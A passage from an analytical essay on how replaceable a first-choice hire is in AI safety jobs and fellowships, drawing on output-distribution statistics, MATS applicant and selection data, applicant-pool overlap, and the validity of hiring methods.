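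The ability factor has a σ of 0.46, the same as for high-complexity jobs in general. But a researcher's contribution also depends on how many papers she writes. In these data, the number of papers is almost unrelated to the ability factor, and multiplying the two gives a σ of about 0.74. With 100 applicants, the gap between the top two would be about 1.3 times an average researcher's output.

That figure probably overstates the differences between people. The number of papers depends on funding, students and co-authors, and the ability factor includes anything that stays the same throughout a career, so a physicist who spends thirty years in a rich laboratory gets credit for some of the laboratory's advantages. The sample leaves out everyone who stopped publishing, which could have the opposite effect by making the remaining physicists look more alike.

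Co-authorship also distorts the counts. O'Boyle and Aguinis gave every author full credit for a paper, so a paper with ten authors counted ten times, and someone in a large, busy group could build up a long record without doing more work than a person writing alone. Some inequality remains when each paper's credit is split between its authors. Among scientists with at least one paper's worth of credit in *Nature*, the top 1% held 14% of the credit after this split.

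Early success also brings resources that make later success easier. Suppose two equally good newcomers apply for the only place with an experienced AI researcher whose team has plenty of computing power. The one who gets it runs large experiments and publishes four papers, while the other works alone on a small budget and publishes one. Two years later, an employer comparing their CVs would see a fourfold difference in publications. Some of that difference exists because the first newcomer has learned more, but much of it is due to the team and the computing power. If the employer would give either of them the same resources, the gap in what they would do there is smaller than the gap in their publications.

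Some evidence from other occupations suggests that support from employers matters. A meta-analysis by Ng and colleagues (2005) found correlations of 0.05 to 0.24 between employers' support for people's careers and those people's salaries and promotions. The strongest of the study's 27 predictors of salary, which included education and cognitive ability, had a correlation of only 0.29. Support may not be the cause of these correlations, because employers may give more of it to people who were already doing well.

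Pay can exaggerate differences in ability for a similar reason. In Gabaix and Landier's model, slightly better chief executives run much bigger companies, so they earn much more.

Counts can also understate differences. A trivial paper and one that opens up a new line of research each count as one paper. Counts can also miss work that doesn't appear on a CV, such as talking a colleague out of a doomed project, which may save six months of work.

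Daniel and Todd still guessed that predicted performance is often heavy-tailed in complex work. They reasoned that performance depends on many factors that multiply, and that employers can measure some of them. But they said the guess relied more on general impressions than on the studies, and that the review had made them slightly less confident. They also cited research, mostly on ordinary jobs, in which traits such as intelligence and personality seemed to add up rather than multiply. Adding many small advantages usually gives a distribution close to a bell curve.

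### How self-selection changes the pool

Applicants for a job may vary much less in how well they could do it than people in general, because, as 80,000 Hours noted, both the weakest and the overqualified tend not to apply. Suppose the output of people who could do a research job follows a bell curve with an SD of 48% of the average. If only those between the average and 2 SDs above it apply, the applicants' SD is just 18% of their own average, which is about the same as for ordinary applicants for mail carrier jobs.

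A small spread among applicants has different implications depending on who is absent, because only the absence of the strongest people shrinks the gap between the first and second choice much. A junior research post may lose its strongest potential applicants to senior posts, while the most senior post in a field doesn't lose applicants this way. The gap could therefore be larger for a research director than for a research assistant, even if the two jobs were equally complex.

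An early filter similarly makes the candidates an employer sees look more alike. Suppose an employer screens 100 applicants, correctly keeps the best 20, and interviews only those. If the applicants' output follows a bell curve with an SD of 48% of their average, the SD among the 20 is about 13% of their own average. The filter doesn't change who the top two are, so the gap between them is still 17% of an average applicant's output, but it is only 10% of an average interviewee's. An employer that remembers only the interviews could reasonably say that everyone was good, and still lose something by missing its first choice.

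With a lognormal distribution, the SD among the 20 would be 25% of their average, and the top gap would be slightly larger. With a Pareto distribution, filtering wouldn't narrow the relative spread at all. Daniel and Todd noticed that wealth and citations tend to be even more unequal within elite groups than in wider ones, and thought this might matter for replaceability in competitive jobs, but they didn't know how general the pattern was. With wealth and citations, success also brings more success, which may not be true of performance in a two-year research post.

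Employers can't easily learn the spread from their own staff either. Marritt simulated a company that hired a fifth of 1,000 applicants every year for five years, dismissed its lowest-rated workers, and lost some of its best workers to other employers. The distribution of the staff's true ability ended up lopsided, with a steep lower edge. Once he added a realistic amount of error to the ratings, their distribution looked much like a bell curve again. A manager could therefore learn little about the staff from a bell curve in the annual appraisals, and even less about the people who applied.

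### Operations, engineering, research and leadership

None of these studies measured people doing AI safety work, so any figure for a particular AI safety role is an extrapolation from other jobs. The closest group is O'Boyle and Aguinis's 3,597 computer scientists, who averaged 1.45 articles with an SD of 1.11, or 77% of the average. The count covers only five journals, though, and AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences or online.

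**Operations.** For routine work such as payroll, visas and office management, the 32% figure for skilled jobs is a reasonable starting point. With 100 applicants, it gives a gap between the top two candidates of 12% to 23% of average output. The gap may be smaller still for tasks with a natural maximum, such as paying everyone correctly and on time. But a mistake can also spoil other people's work. If a researcher's visa application goes wrong, her whole project may stop. In roles where such failures are likely, a careful candidate may be worth much more than the number of tasks she completes would suggest.

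For engineering, the 48% figure is a better guide, though some people would call it far too low. Many people claim that the best programmers produce ten times as much as the average, and Daniel and Todd found a similar claim about creative and inventive work in a Netflix presentation, which gave no source. They accept the much weaker claim that some software engineers produce ten times as much as others. With a σ of 0.46, the best of 100 engineers typically produces about ten times as much as the worst, but only about 18% more than the second-best. For the best of 100 to produce ten times as much as the median engineer, σ would have to be about 0.9. So an employer can have seen one engineer produce ten times as much as another and still have a close second choice when hiring.

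**Research.** The range is widest here, from a gap of 17% of average output if output follows a bell curve to about 130% if the physicists' differences in both ability and number of papers carry over. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley gave a plausible reason to expect a long tail. He suggested that publishing depends on eight abilities that multiply together, including finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and writing it up. If so, someone 10% better at each would produce more than twice as much.

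Useful work might also be more unequally distributed than papers. Daniel and Todd asked whether people in young fields without established methods, perhaps including parts of AI safety, need to pass some threshold of performance to have any impact. If so, a first choice just above the threshold would have some impact and a runner-up just below it would have none, even if they were nearly identical in skill. But if both candidates were comfortably above the threshold, both might solve the problem, and the better one's extra skill would add little.

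**Leadership.** Directors' decisions affect everyone else's output, so a small difference in judgement can have large effects in a big organisation. But a company's results depend on the market, the staff and luck as well as its leader. About 75% of startup founders end up with nothing, and many of them may have been as capable as founders who got rich. A large Swedish study of men found that the median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% of the population for cognitive ability, and in the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height. This suggests that many people who never run a large company have similar measured traits.

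A bad director can also do more damage than a bad researcher, by losing the organisation's best staff or its funders. Daniel and Todd thought it worth investigating whether harm, too, comes mostly from a few extreme cases. If it does, hiring the runner-up as director might be worse than hiring no one, and the employer would be right to leave the post open even if hundreds of people had applied.

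## How many people apply for AI safety roles and fellowships, and how many are real contenders?

An employer's first choice is harder to replace when few other applicants are serious contenders, and the number of applications is a poor guide to how many are. The most detailed figures come from MATS. In its summer 2026 round, MATS had 17 applicants per offer, but its mentors' ranked lists contained only 1.5 people per offer.

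Mentors at MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) work alone or in small groups called streams, each with its own research agenda. The streams belong to broader tracks such as theory or policy. Applicants compete for places in particular streams rather than for a general place in the fellowship.

### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

Applicants first described their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks. A language model screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and language models scored the rest against written criteria. In the empirical track, research skills counted for half of the score, technical skills for 35% and soft skills for 15%. The roughly 600 people with the best scores advanced to mentor review, where they could apply to individual streams. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes three other routes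 that let in people who had not met the cutoff.

The streams invited some of these people to work tests or interviews and then submitted ranked lists. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the totals used to calculate the last column.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants | People per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | 17.5 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 15.8 |
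| Reached mentor review | 804 | 36.5% | 6.4 |
| Engaged by at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% | 4.1 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 1.5 |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 1.0 |
| Waitlisted | 63 | 2.9% | 0.5 |

The number of contenders is probably between 189 and 519, or between 1.5 and 4 for each offer. The higher figure is too high, because streams use work tests to find out whom they would want, and many people fail. The lower figure may be too low, because a stream with one or two places has little reason to rank everyone it would accept.

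MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 108 people accepted their offers, which means 18 didn't. The waitlist had 63 people, more than three times the number needed to fill those 18 places, but a policy stream that loses its first choice has little use for someone waitlisted for a theory stream.

All these figures come from the analysis of the selection process by MATS (2026), which names no author, so its totals are worth checking against the fellowship's website. There, MATS says that the summer 2026 programme has 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and that it selects about 4–7% of applicants. These figures imply between 1,700 and 3,000 applicants, which fits the total of 2,203. The count at mentor review is less certain, because the page on matching gives it as 1,059 instead of 804 without explaining the difference.

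The competition also varied by track:

| Track | Applied | Passed first screen | Reached mentor review | Ranked | Offered a place | Offers as a share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 1,592 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 600 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 402 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 341 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |
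| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 214 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% |

The applicant counts for the five tracks add up to 3,465, over 50% more than the number of people who applied, because anyone who chose two tracks appears in both rows. For the same reason, an offer in the theory row may have come from an empirical stream.

Even so, streams looking for theorists may have had more good candidates to spare than streams looking for governance researchers, although the governance tracks also had plenty of applicants. Of the 75 theory applicants whom a stream ranked, 39 ended up on the waitlist, compared with 5 of 25 in technical governance.

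### The pool for a single place

The choice between a first and second candidate happens within a stream, where the numbers are much smaller again. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* covers 25 streams, which each ranked between 5 and 24 people, with a median of 7. A joint stream of mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations ranked six. The analysis leaves out streams that ranked fewer than five people, so the typical list may be even shorter. It also leaves out one mentor who runs his own selection process.

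If the quality of seven contenders is normally distributed, the expected gap between the best and second-best is 0.59 of the contenders' standard deviation (SD). The same calculation for all 2,203 applicants gives about 0.27 of the whole pool's SD, which could be a very misleading guide to how replaceable a stream's first choice is.

The lists also overlapped. The 25 streams' lists contained 206 rankings but only 189 different people, so at least some of the people one mentor could have treated as a second choice were also on another mentor's list.

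### Other programmes and employers

Applications to MATS have increased, though not steadily. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 1,184 completed applications for the summer 2024 round, followed by 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210 (including seven duplicates) for later rounds. For summer 2025, MATS received 1,454 completed applications and took 98 fellows.

Figures for jobs are patchier. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a forum article based on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people on the hiring side, gives one of the largest: 670 applications to an unnamed organisation for a single special projects post. A staff member at 80,000 Hours recalled that its record was around 500 applicants, in a recent hiring round for advisers, but warned that this might be wrong.

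| Round | Year | Applicants | Places | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer | 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 5.7% |
| MATS, summer | 2025 | 1,454 | 98 fellows | 6.7% |
| Special projects post, unnamed organisation | not given | 670 | 1 | 0.15% |
| 80,000 Hours adviser (from memory) | not given | about 500 | not given | unknown |

A fellowship has many places for different kinds of researcher, while the special projects post had only one. A general role like this may also attract people from many professions who wouldn't apply to do research on neural networks. The drop from 6% to 0.15% therefore doesn't mean that the post was forty times harder to get than a fellowship.

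Other research programmes are mostly smaller than MATS. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit of 17 programmes, lists 12 to 16 places at LASR Labs, a research programme in London, and 30 at ARENA, which teaches technical skills. All 17 programmes turn away a large majority of applicants. According to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, each fellowship sends hundreds and sometimes thousands of rejections.

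The openings people talk about are probably more crowded than most. The staff member also pointed out that the 80,000 Hours job board listed 715 jobs, while perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 people considered themselves part of the effective altruism movement, where many AI safety organisations recruit. Those people couldn't supply hundreds of applicants for every job.

One hiring manager interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked immediately qualified to advance. Twenty would be 4% of a round of 500 applicants. But looking qualified on paper is a weak test. Another organisation found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. A count based on applications can include people the employer would later reject and miss others it would have wanted.

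Employers also have little time to read each application. Reported reading times range from 30 seconds for a CV to about five minutes for a candidate. At those rates, 670 applications would take roughly six hours to a week and a half of full-time work.

### Cheaper applications and AI-written text

If applying takes an hour, many people will try for a place they are unlikely to get. MATS (2026) shortened its form for the summer 2026 round, and most people finished it in one or two hours. Applications rose by 71% from the previous round. The shorter form may explain only part of the increase, because the programme and interest in AI safety were also growing.

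Most of the effort now comes after the initial application, from the people who get through it. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an applicant to the following round who spent 35 to 40 hours applying. The initial application took only two of those hours, and essays for individual streams took more than half of the total. Everyone who completes the initial application counts as an applicant, including people who would never have spent the remaining hours.

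Language models make applying even easier. MATS ran applicants' answers through Pangram, which estimates whether a text is AI-generated. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants, or 37%. Pangram flagged about half of the answers to the technical governance questions, but only 7% of the main writing samples. Some of these flags will be mistakes, especially for people who wrote in a second language and used ChatGPT to correct their English.

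Some of those 772 people were contenders, so subtracting them all from the pool would be wrong. On an essay question that most applicants answered, streams ranked 5.1% of the people whose answers Pangram flagged, or about 22 people, and 9.7% of those whose answers it classed as human. Given one ranked and one unranked applicant, choosing the one with less AI-generated text would identify the ranked applicant about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

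AI-written applications may do more harm by making good and bad applicants look alike. Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this in *Making Talk Cheap*, using data from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Employers there would pay considerably more for workers who tailored their applications to the job before AI writing tools arrived, but not afterwards. Tailoring a letter used to take time, and the workers who did it tended to be better.

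The two economists then simulated a market in which employers learn nothing about ability from written applications. Employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often than before, and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. AI safety employers usually set work tests as well, so they should lose less information than someone hiring a freelancer from a short proposal. But they can only test the applicants they have already shortlisted.

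Some recruiters interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* complained that some CVs matched the job description too precisely to be authentic. One had spoken to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their own CVs.

Rejecting every application that looks AI-written may exclude good candidates. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* examined a hiring process in which about 60% of applicants relied on AI-generated text. Human screeners marked them down, although the formal criteria didn't mention AI use. Letting an algorithm make the decisions instead raised the rate of successful hires by 11 percentage points, or 73%. The screeners may have been rejecting good candidates for using AI, but the improvement could also have come from avoiding their other mistakes.

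### The same people in many pools

People who want to work in AI safety usually apply to several places. LASR Labs points applicants to MATS, PIBBSS, the Pivotal Research Fellowship and ERA as similar programmes. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* draws on rejection letters that its author and a group of colleagues received from about 20 organisations.

The MATS applicant who spent 35 to 40 hours applied to nine streams and was rejected by all but the OpenAI stream. The Astra fellowship and OpenAI's own safety fellowship had already rejected the same person. Adding up the figures for each pool would count this person eleven times, as ten rejected applicants and one successful one.

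Overlap among the strongest candidates matters more, because several mentors can want the same person. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* (2024) describes an applicant who received interview invitations from 12 of the 40 mentors in that round and offers from five, then chose to do something else. The applicant later learned that this was an unusual number of offers, so most contenders probably overlap less.

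Many people also apply more than once. MATS encourages rejected applicants to try again, says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times, and lets applicants from earlier 2026 rounds reuse their answers. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Streams ranked 15.2% of the returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants.

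Returning applicants made up 86 of the 188 ranked people whose history is known, or 46%. Some had presumably improved since their last attempt, and people who had come close before may have been more likely to try again. Because some people applied more than once, the 7,022 applications in the five most recent rounds in the analysis overstate the number of applicants. Adding up the contenders from each round would probably overstate the number of contenders even more.

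Many people rejected by one programme find a place in another. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from AI safety research programmes in 2026. That is about as many as applied to MATS that summer, although some fellows will have attended more than one programme.

To measure the overlap, employers would have to compare their lists of applicants. Kairos, an organisation that runs several training programmes, is building a database that employers could use to share this information with applicants' consent. Until real figures are available, a hypothetical example can show how much the overlap might matter.

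### Ten rounds of 500 applications

Suppose ten employers each advertise one job and receive 500 applications. The 5,000 applications come from 1,200 people, of whom 600 apply for two of the jobs, 400 for five and 200 for nine. The employers hire ten people and send 4,990 rejections. Anyone who counted each rejection as a different person would think that nearly 5,000 people wanted to work in the field and couldn't, when the true number is 1,190.

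Now suppose each of the ten employers finds 20 contenders, and each contender is in the running for five of the ten jobs. There are then 40 contenders, or four per job. Adding up the employers' counts would give 200, or 20 per job, because it counts each person five times. After the employers fill all ten jobs, 30 contenders are left.

Overlap between applicant pools doesn't change an employer's count of 500 applicants and 20 contenders, or the gap in quality between its first and second choice. But it makes the second choice less likely to be available. The first choice may decline because another employer has made her an offer, and the runner-up may be about to decline for the same reason.

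Suppose the first choice declines and each of the other contenders has an even chance of having already taken another job. The employer then gets its second choice half the time, its third choice a quarter of the time, and so on. On average, it drops two places in its ranking instead of one.

The cost of this depends on the gaps further down. Under an exponential distribution, the average gaps from the top down are 1 SD, half an SD, a third of an SD and so on. The employer always loses the first gap, loses the second half the time, and loses the third a quarter of the time:

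expected loss = 1 + (1/2 × 1/2) + (1/4 × 1/3) + … ≈ 1.39 SDs

This employer's loss when it misses its first choice is therefore 39% larger than the gap between the top two applicants. An employer with the same 500 applicants could avoid much of that extra loss by making its offers before the others do.

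## Can a selection process tell the best candidate from the runner-up?

A selection process can usually separate strong candidates from weak ones, but it can rarely identify the better of its top two. The gaps in the earlier sections are between the candidates who really are best and second-best, but an employer has only scores to go by. How much of a lead in scores reflects a real difference depends on the scores' validity, meaning their correlation with later performance.

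### How error shrinks a lead

Suppose scores and quality both follow bell curves, and measure each in SDs from its own average. If the validity is ρ, people with a score of s have an average quality of ρ × s. At ρ = 0.5, someone who scores 2 SDs above average will typically be only 1 SD better than the average candidate, because some of her high score was luck. So if two candidates' scores differ by d:

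expected gap in quality = ρ × d

People with the same score still differ in quality, with a variance of 1 − ρ². For the difference between two people, the variance is twice that. The chance that the higher scorer really is better is therefore:

Φ(ρd / √(2(1 − ρ²)))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z SDs above its average. With 100 applicants, the top two scores are on average 0.36 SDs apart. At ρ = 0.5, the first choice is better than the second by 0.18 SDs on average, and the probability that the employer has put them in the right order is 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

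| Validity | Expected gap in quality, 100 applicants | Chance that the first choice is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.11 SD | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.18 SD | 56% |
| 0.7 | 0.25 SD | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.32 SD | 70% |
| 1 | 0.36 SD | 100% |

At ρ = 0.5, an employer would need to see a lead of 3.1 SDs to be 90% sure that the first choice is better than the second. That is more than the usual gap between an average applicant and the best of 300.

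The best person in the pool may not be one of the top two scorers. The top scorer of 100 averages 2.51 SDs above the mean in score but only 1.25 in quality, while the best person averages 2.51 in quality. An employer that hires its first choice therefore gets someone who is, on average, 1.25 SDs worse than the best applicant. That is seven times as much as it loses if its first choice declines and it hires the second. The best applicant's score averages only 1.25 SDs above the mean, which would put her around eleventh out of 100, so the employer may have rejected her CV.

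The winner's score is also likely to be too high, because the highest of several scores tends to go to someone whose errors helped her. If eight equally good candidates take a test with independent, normally distributed errors, then on average the top mark will be too high by 1.42 SDs of the error, and the winner will appear to lead the runner-up by 0.57 SDs. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) gives a formula for the largest possible average overestimate when everyone's errors are independent and follow the same distribution, whatever its shape. For eight candidates, the maximum is 1.81 SDs.

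More assessments help if their errors are independent. If one interviewer's scores have a validity of 0.5, averaging the scores of four equally good interviewers increases it to 0.76. With 100 applicants, that raises the chance of getting the top two in the right order to about 62%. The gain is smaller if all four have read the same impressive CV or talked to each other before scoring.

### Heavy tails in quality and in error

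When output is lognormal, error shrinks the gap even more. Suppose assessors' errors are proportional, so that they might overrate anyone by a third, whether she is ordinary or outstanding. If ρ is the correlation between their scores and the logarithm of output, the output an employer can expect from each candidate, given her score, is also lognormally distributed, but with a spread of ρσ instead of σ.

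The earlier threshold of about 0.4 for σ therefore applies to ρσ instead. At ρ = 0.5, a larger pool widens the expected gap between the first and second choice only if σ is above about 0.8. The table shows that gap as a share of the average applicant's output, for complex jobs in general (σ = 0.46) and for a job where output varies much more (σ = 1).

| | 10 applicants | 100 applicants | 1,000 applicants |
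|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.46, no error | 43% | 46% | 52% |
| σ = 0.46, validity 0.5 | 17% | 14% | 13% |
| σ = 1, no error | 160% | 280% | 460% |
| σ = 1, validity 0.5 | 50% | 55% | 65% |

For complex jobs in general, when employers assess candidates with error, a larger pool slightly narrows the gap between the first and second choice instead of widening it. With σ = 1, a larger pool still widens the gap, but with 100 applicants the gap is a fifth of what it would be if the employer could observe quality. A few candidates may be far better than the rest without the employer being able to tell which ones.

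Heavy-tailed errors are worse. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a mathematical analysis of strong selection on a flawed measure, treats a score as quality plus an independent error. If the tail of the errors thins out faster than an exponential's, the expected quality of the people above a cutoff keeps rising as the cutoff rises. But if the errors have a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of quality, expected quality eventually falls back to the population average, because past some point a very high score is more likely to come from a large error than from an exceptional candidate.

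When a take-home test badly overrates a candidate, the candidate may have had help. MATS gave summer 2026 applicants a test of research taste, and those who cheated scored high, but streams rarely ranked them.

*A Bias of Screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2019) shows that errors needn't be very large to cause this problem. In its example, 40% of the papers a journal receives deserve a B+ and the best 10% deserve an A−. Referees grade 80% of papers correctly, 10% two grades too high and 10% two grades too low. If the editor publishes only the top-graded 5%, four-fifths of them are B+ papers that the referees overrated. If she publishes the top 13%, most of them deserve an A−. The top 5% are therefore worse, on average, than the papers graded just below them.

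An employer that judges exceptional people better than ordinary ones can still give ordinary people the highest scores. Suppose it scores everyone more than 1 SD from the average perfectly but makes large errors about everyone else. In a big enough pool, the highest scores will all go to people near the average whom it overrated.

### How valid are hiring methods?

The best evidence on validity comes from ordinary jobs. In 1998, Schmidt and Hunter summarised decades of studies that correlated workers' scores on various hiring methods with their later performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that many of these correlations had been overestimated, mostly by 0.1 to 0.2.

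| Method | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The dispute is about range restriction. An employer only learns how well people perform if it hires them, and the people it hires mostly scored well. Since their scores are similar, differences in their performance come mainly from other things, so scores correlate less with performance among them than they would among all applicants. For example, if an employer hired the top 6% of applicants strictly by score, a validity of 0.5 among all applicants would appear as a correlation of about 0.2 among its staff.

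Researchers therefore adjust the correlations upwards. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that earlier researchers adjusted too much. About 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom the employer had chosen by other means. These employees' scores varied nearly as much as applicants' would, so the correlations needed little adjustment, but researchers had applied the large corrections that suited studies of applicants.

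Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) argue in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"* that the new ranking is flawed because it corrects some methods for range restriction and not others. Even if they are right about the ranking, both sets of figures are far too low for an employer to separate two close candidates.

Validity also varies a lot between employers. For structured interviews, in which everyone answers the same questions, Sackett and colleagues estimate that the middle 80% of validities fall between 0.18 and 0.66. They suggest that some of this variation comes from how carefully organisations design their methods. Combining methods also raises validity. Structured interviews combined with five kinds of test or questionnaire reached a validity of 0.61 when given the best weights.

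A validity of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable assumption for an AI safety employer that uses a good trial task and a structured interview. It is too high for one that relies on CVs and an unstructured interview. With 100 applicants and a validity of 0.19, the figure for unstructured interviews, the employer would get its top two in the right order 52% of the time.

### What predicted performance at MATS?

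*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, from the AI safety research fellowship MATS, covers three cohorts. It compares what MATS knew about fellows when they applied with mentors' later ratings of their domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission.

| Cohort | Fellows | Variance in ratings explained | What meaningless features would explain | Estimate after adjustment |
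|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 8% | 9% | 0% |
| 8 | 67 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| 9 | 55 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

MATS's commentary puts the share explained at under 25%, but two of the three figures in its table are higher. Overfitting also makes the figures themselves too high. A formula with several features, fitted to only 55 or 67 people, can pick up chance results, such as the two fellows with doctorates having an unusually good summer.

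The last two columns show roughly how much this matters, assuming the formula had five features for cohort 7 (a coding test, education, and counts of skills at three levels of expertise) and nine for the later cohorts, which also had four reviewer scores. Nine random features would "explain" about 17% of the variation in the ratings of 55 people. After a standard adjustment for this, the correlations between the application features and the ratings are about 0, 0.48 and 0.34.

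The four reviewers' scores may contain most of the useful information. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that in cohort 9 those scores alone explained 18% of the variance, or 12% after the same adjustment. Knowing whether a referee worked at an AI safety organisation added nothing.

Overfitting also affects MATS's attempt to predict which fellows would go on to publish. Given one fellow who published and one who didn't, its formulas would rank the one who published higher 72% to 78% of the time. But *Do application features predict post-program publications?* tested each formula on the same fellows used to build it, and warns that the results are probably optimistic. For one cohort, the test included only 26 fellows, and the plausible range ran from 54%, barely better than chance, to 94%.

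Two other problems make the application features look less predictive than they are. Only fellows received ratings, which causes range restriction, and a mentor's rating is an imperfect measure of how good a fellow is. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four ratings, so a mentor who liked a fellow tended to rate her highly on everything. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 between the mentors' ratings and the grades separate reviewers gave the fellows' research plans.

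If mentors' ratings are about as reliable as Sackett and colleagues assumed supervisors' ratings to be, correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation for cohort 9 from 0.34 to 0.44, and correcting for range restriction would raise it further. The MATS data are consistent with a true validity of 0.5, but also with 0.3 or 0.7.

Better data wouldn't necessarily show that applications predict more. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied students in American MD-PhD programmes, which train people as both doctors and researchers. None of the applicant measures they examined predicted how students did in the programme, even when they compared the top fifth of applicants with the bottom fifth. But they could only follow people who had been admitted, so range restriction affects their results too.

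#### The coding test

In a pair of MATS applicants where one got in and the other didn't, the successful one would have the higher coding test score 70% to 78% of the time. But MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 between fellows' test scores and their mentors' ratings. With only 57 to 71 fellows in each cohort, any one of these correlations could easily be off by 0.2. Their average is −0.09, with a plausible range from −0.23 to 0.05.

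MATS concluded that the test doesn't predict performance and that MATS should drop it or give it less weight. The evidence for giving the test less weight is stronger than the evidence that it is useless. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (Small, 2017) simulated students whose performance depended equally on a test score and on research experience, each of which had a correlation of 0.5 with performance. The simulated universities admitted 23% of them.

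When these universities gave the test twice as much weight as experience, test scores had no significant correlation with performance among the students they admitted. In the weaker half of those students, the correlation was clearly negative. Students with low test scores had got in because they had a lot of experience, while those with high scores had little. MATS fellows with poor coding scores may similarly have had something else that impressed a mentor.

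So a correlation near zero among fellows could mean that the test measures nothing useful, or that it measures something useful and MATS relied on it too much. To find out which, MATS would have to admit some people without looking at their test scores.

#### The central score

For summer 2026, MATS gave each applicant to its empirical track a central score. MATS had no mentor ratings for the cohort when it analysed the process, so it could only test the score by checking whether streams ranked the people with high scores. Across the whole track, a randomly chosen ranked applicant would have a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one 82% of the time. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* notes that this is partly circular, because most applicants with low scores never reached the streams. Among applicants who did reach them, the figure was 68%.

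Adding other information to the score hardly helped. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that the most useful addition, one part of the research-taste test, improved accuracy in these comparisons by about 5 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. The score also didn't predict how applicants did on a take-home test that Anthropic designed. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the two for 87 people, all of whom had already passed several rounds of selection.

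The correlation between a stream's own ranking and the central score ranged from −0.60 for two streams to 0.88 for another, and it was negative for seven of the 25. MATS suggests that some streams were either finding something the score missed or ranking on noise. But correlations vary a lot by chance in lists of 5 to 24 people, and the spread around the average of 0.15 was almost exactly what chance would produce if every stream agreed with the score to the same slight extent. The lists are therefore evidence that the score is a weak guide to the order of people near the top. They provide hardly any evidence that some mentors follow it more closely than others.

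The table in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* doesn't support its claim that there is a firm floor in the score below which streams almost never rank anyone, or its recommendation to reject everyone under the 30th or 40th percentile of those who reach mentor review. Streams ranked 19% of the people in the lowest tenth, 7% in the second, 30% in the third and 2% in the fourth, compared with 38% in the highest. A cutoff at the 30th percentile would have removed 32 of the 130 people whom streams ranked.

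Many of those 32 probably reached the streams by a route that didn't depend on the score. For example, MATS let in 14 people with low scores because they had done well on the coding test, and streams ranked five of them. Streams ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had come through in the normal way. The score may be a useful filter for applicants MATS knows nothing else about, but a strict minimum score would have excluded some people whom mentors wanted.

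### Two student fellowships

Two university groups have run similar checks on introductory fellowships about effective altruism, and their results seem at first to conflict. Both fellowships were mostly reading and discussion, so they are a less direct guide to research jobs than MATS.

Yale's group interviewed applicants, scored them on several criteria and admitted about 15 at a time. It later ranked the fellows by how involved they became, from dropping out to running the group. Across four cohorts, the correlations between interview scores and later involvement were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. The organisers had already noticed that some people who barely got in had become extremely engaged. They decided to accept everyone above a basic standard, as space allowed.

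The cohorts were so small that each result is compatible with a wide range of correlations. All four 95% confidence intervals include 0.5, though four results near zero make a correlation that high less likely. Critics also pointed out the range restriction. One compared it to finding that height doesn't predict salary among professional basketball players and concluding that teams shouldn't look for tall people. The organisers replied that in some rounds they had admitted most of the people they interviewed.

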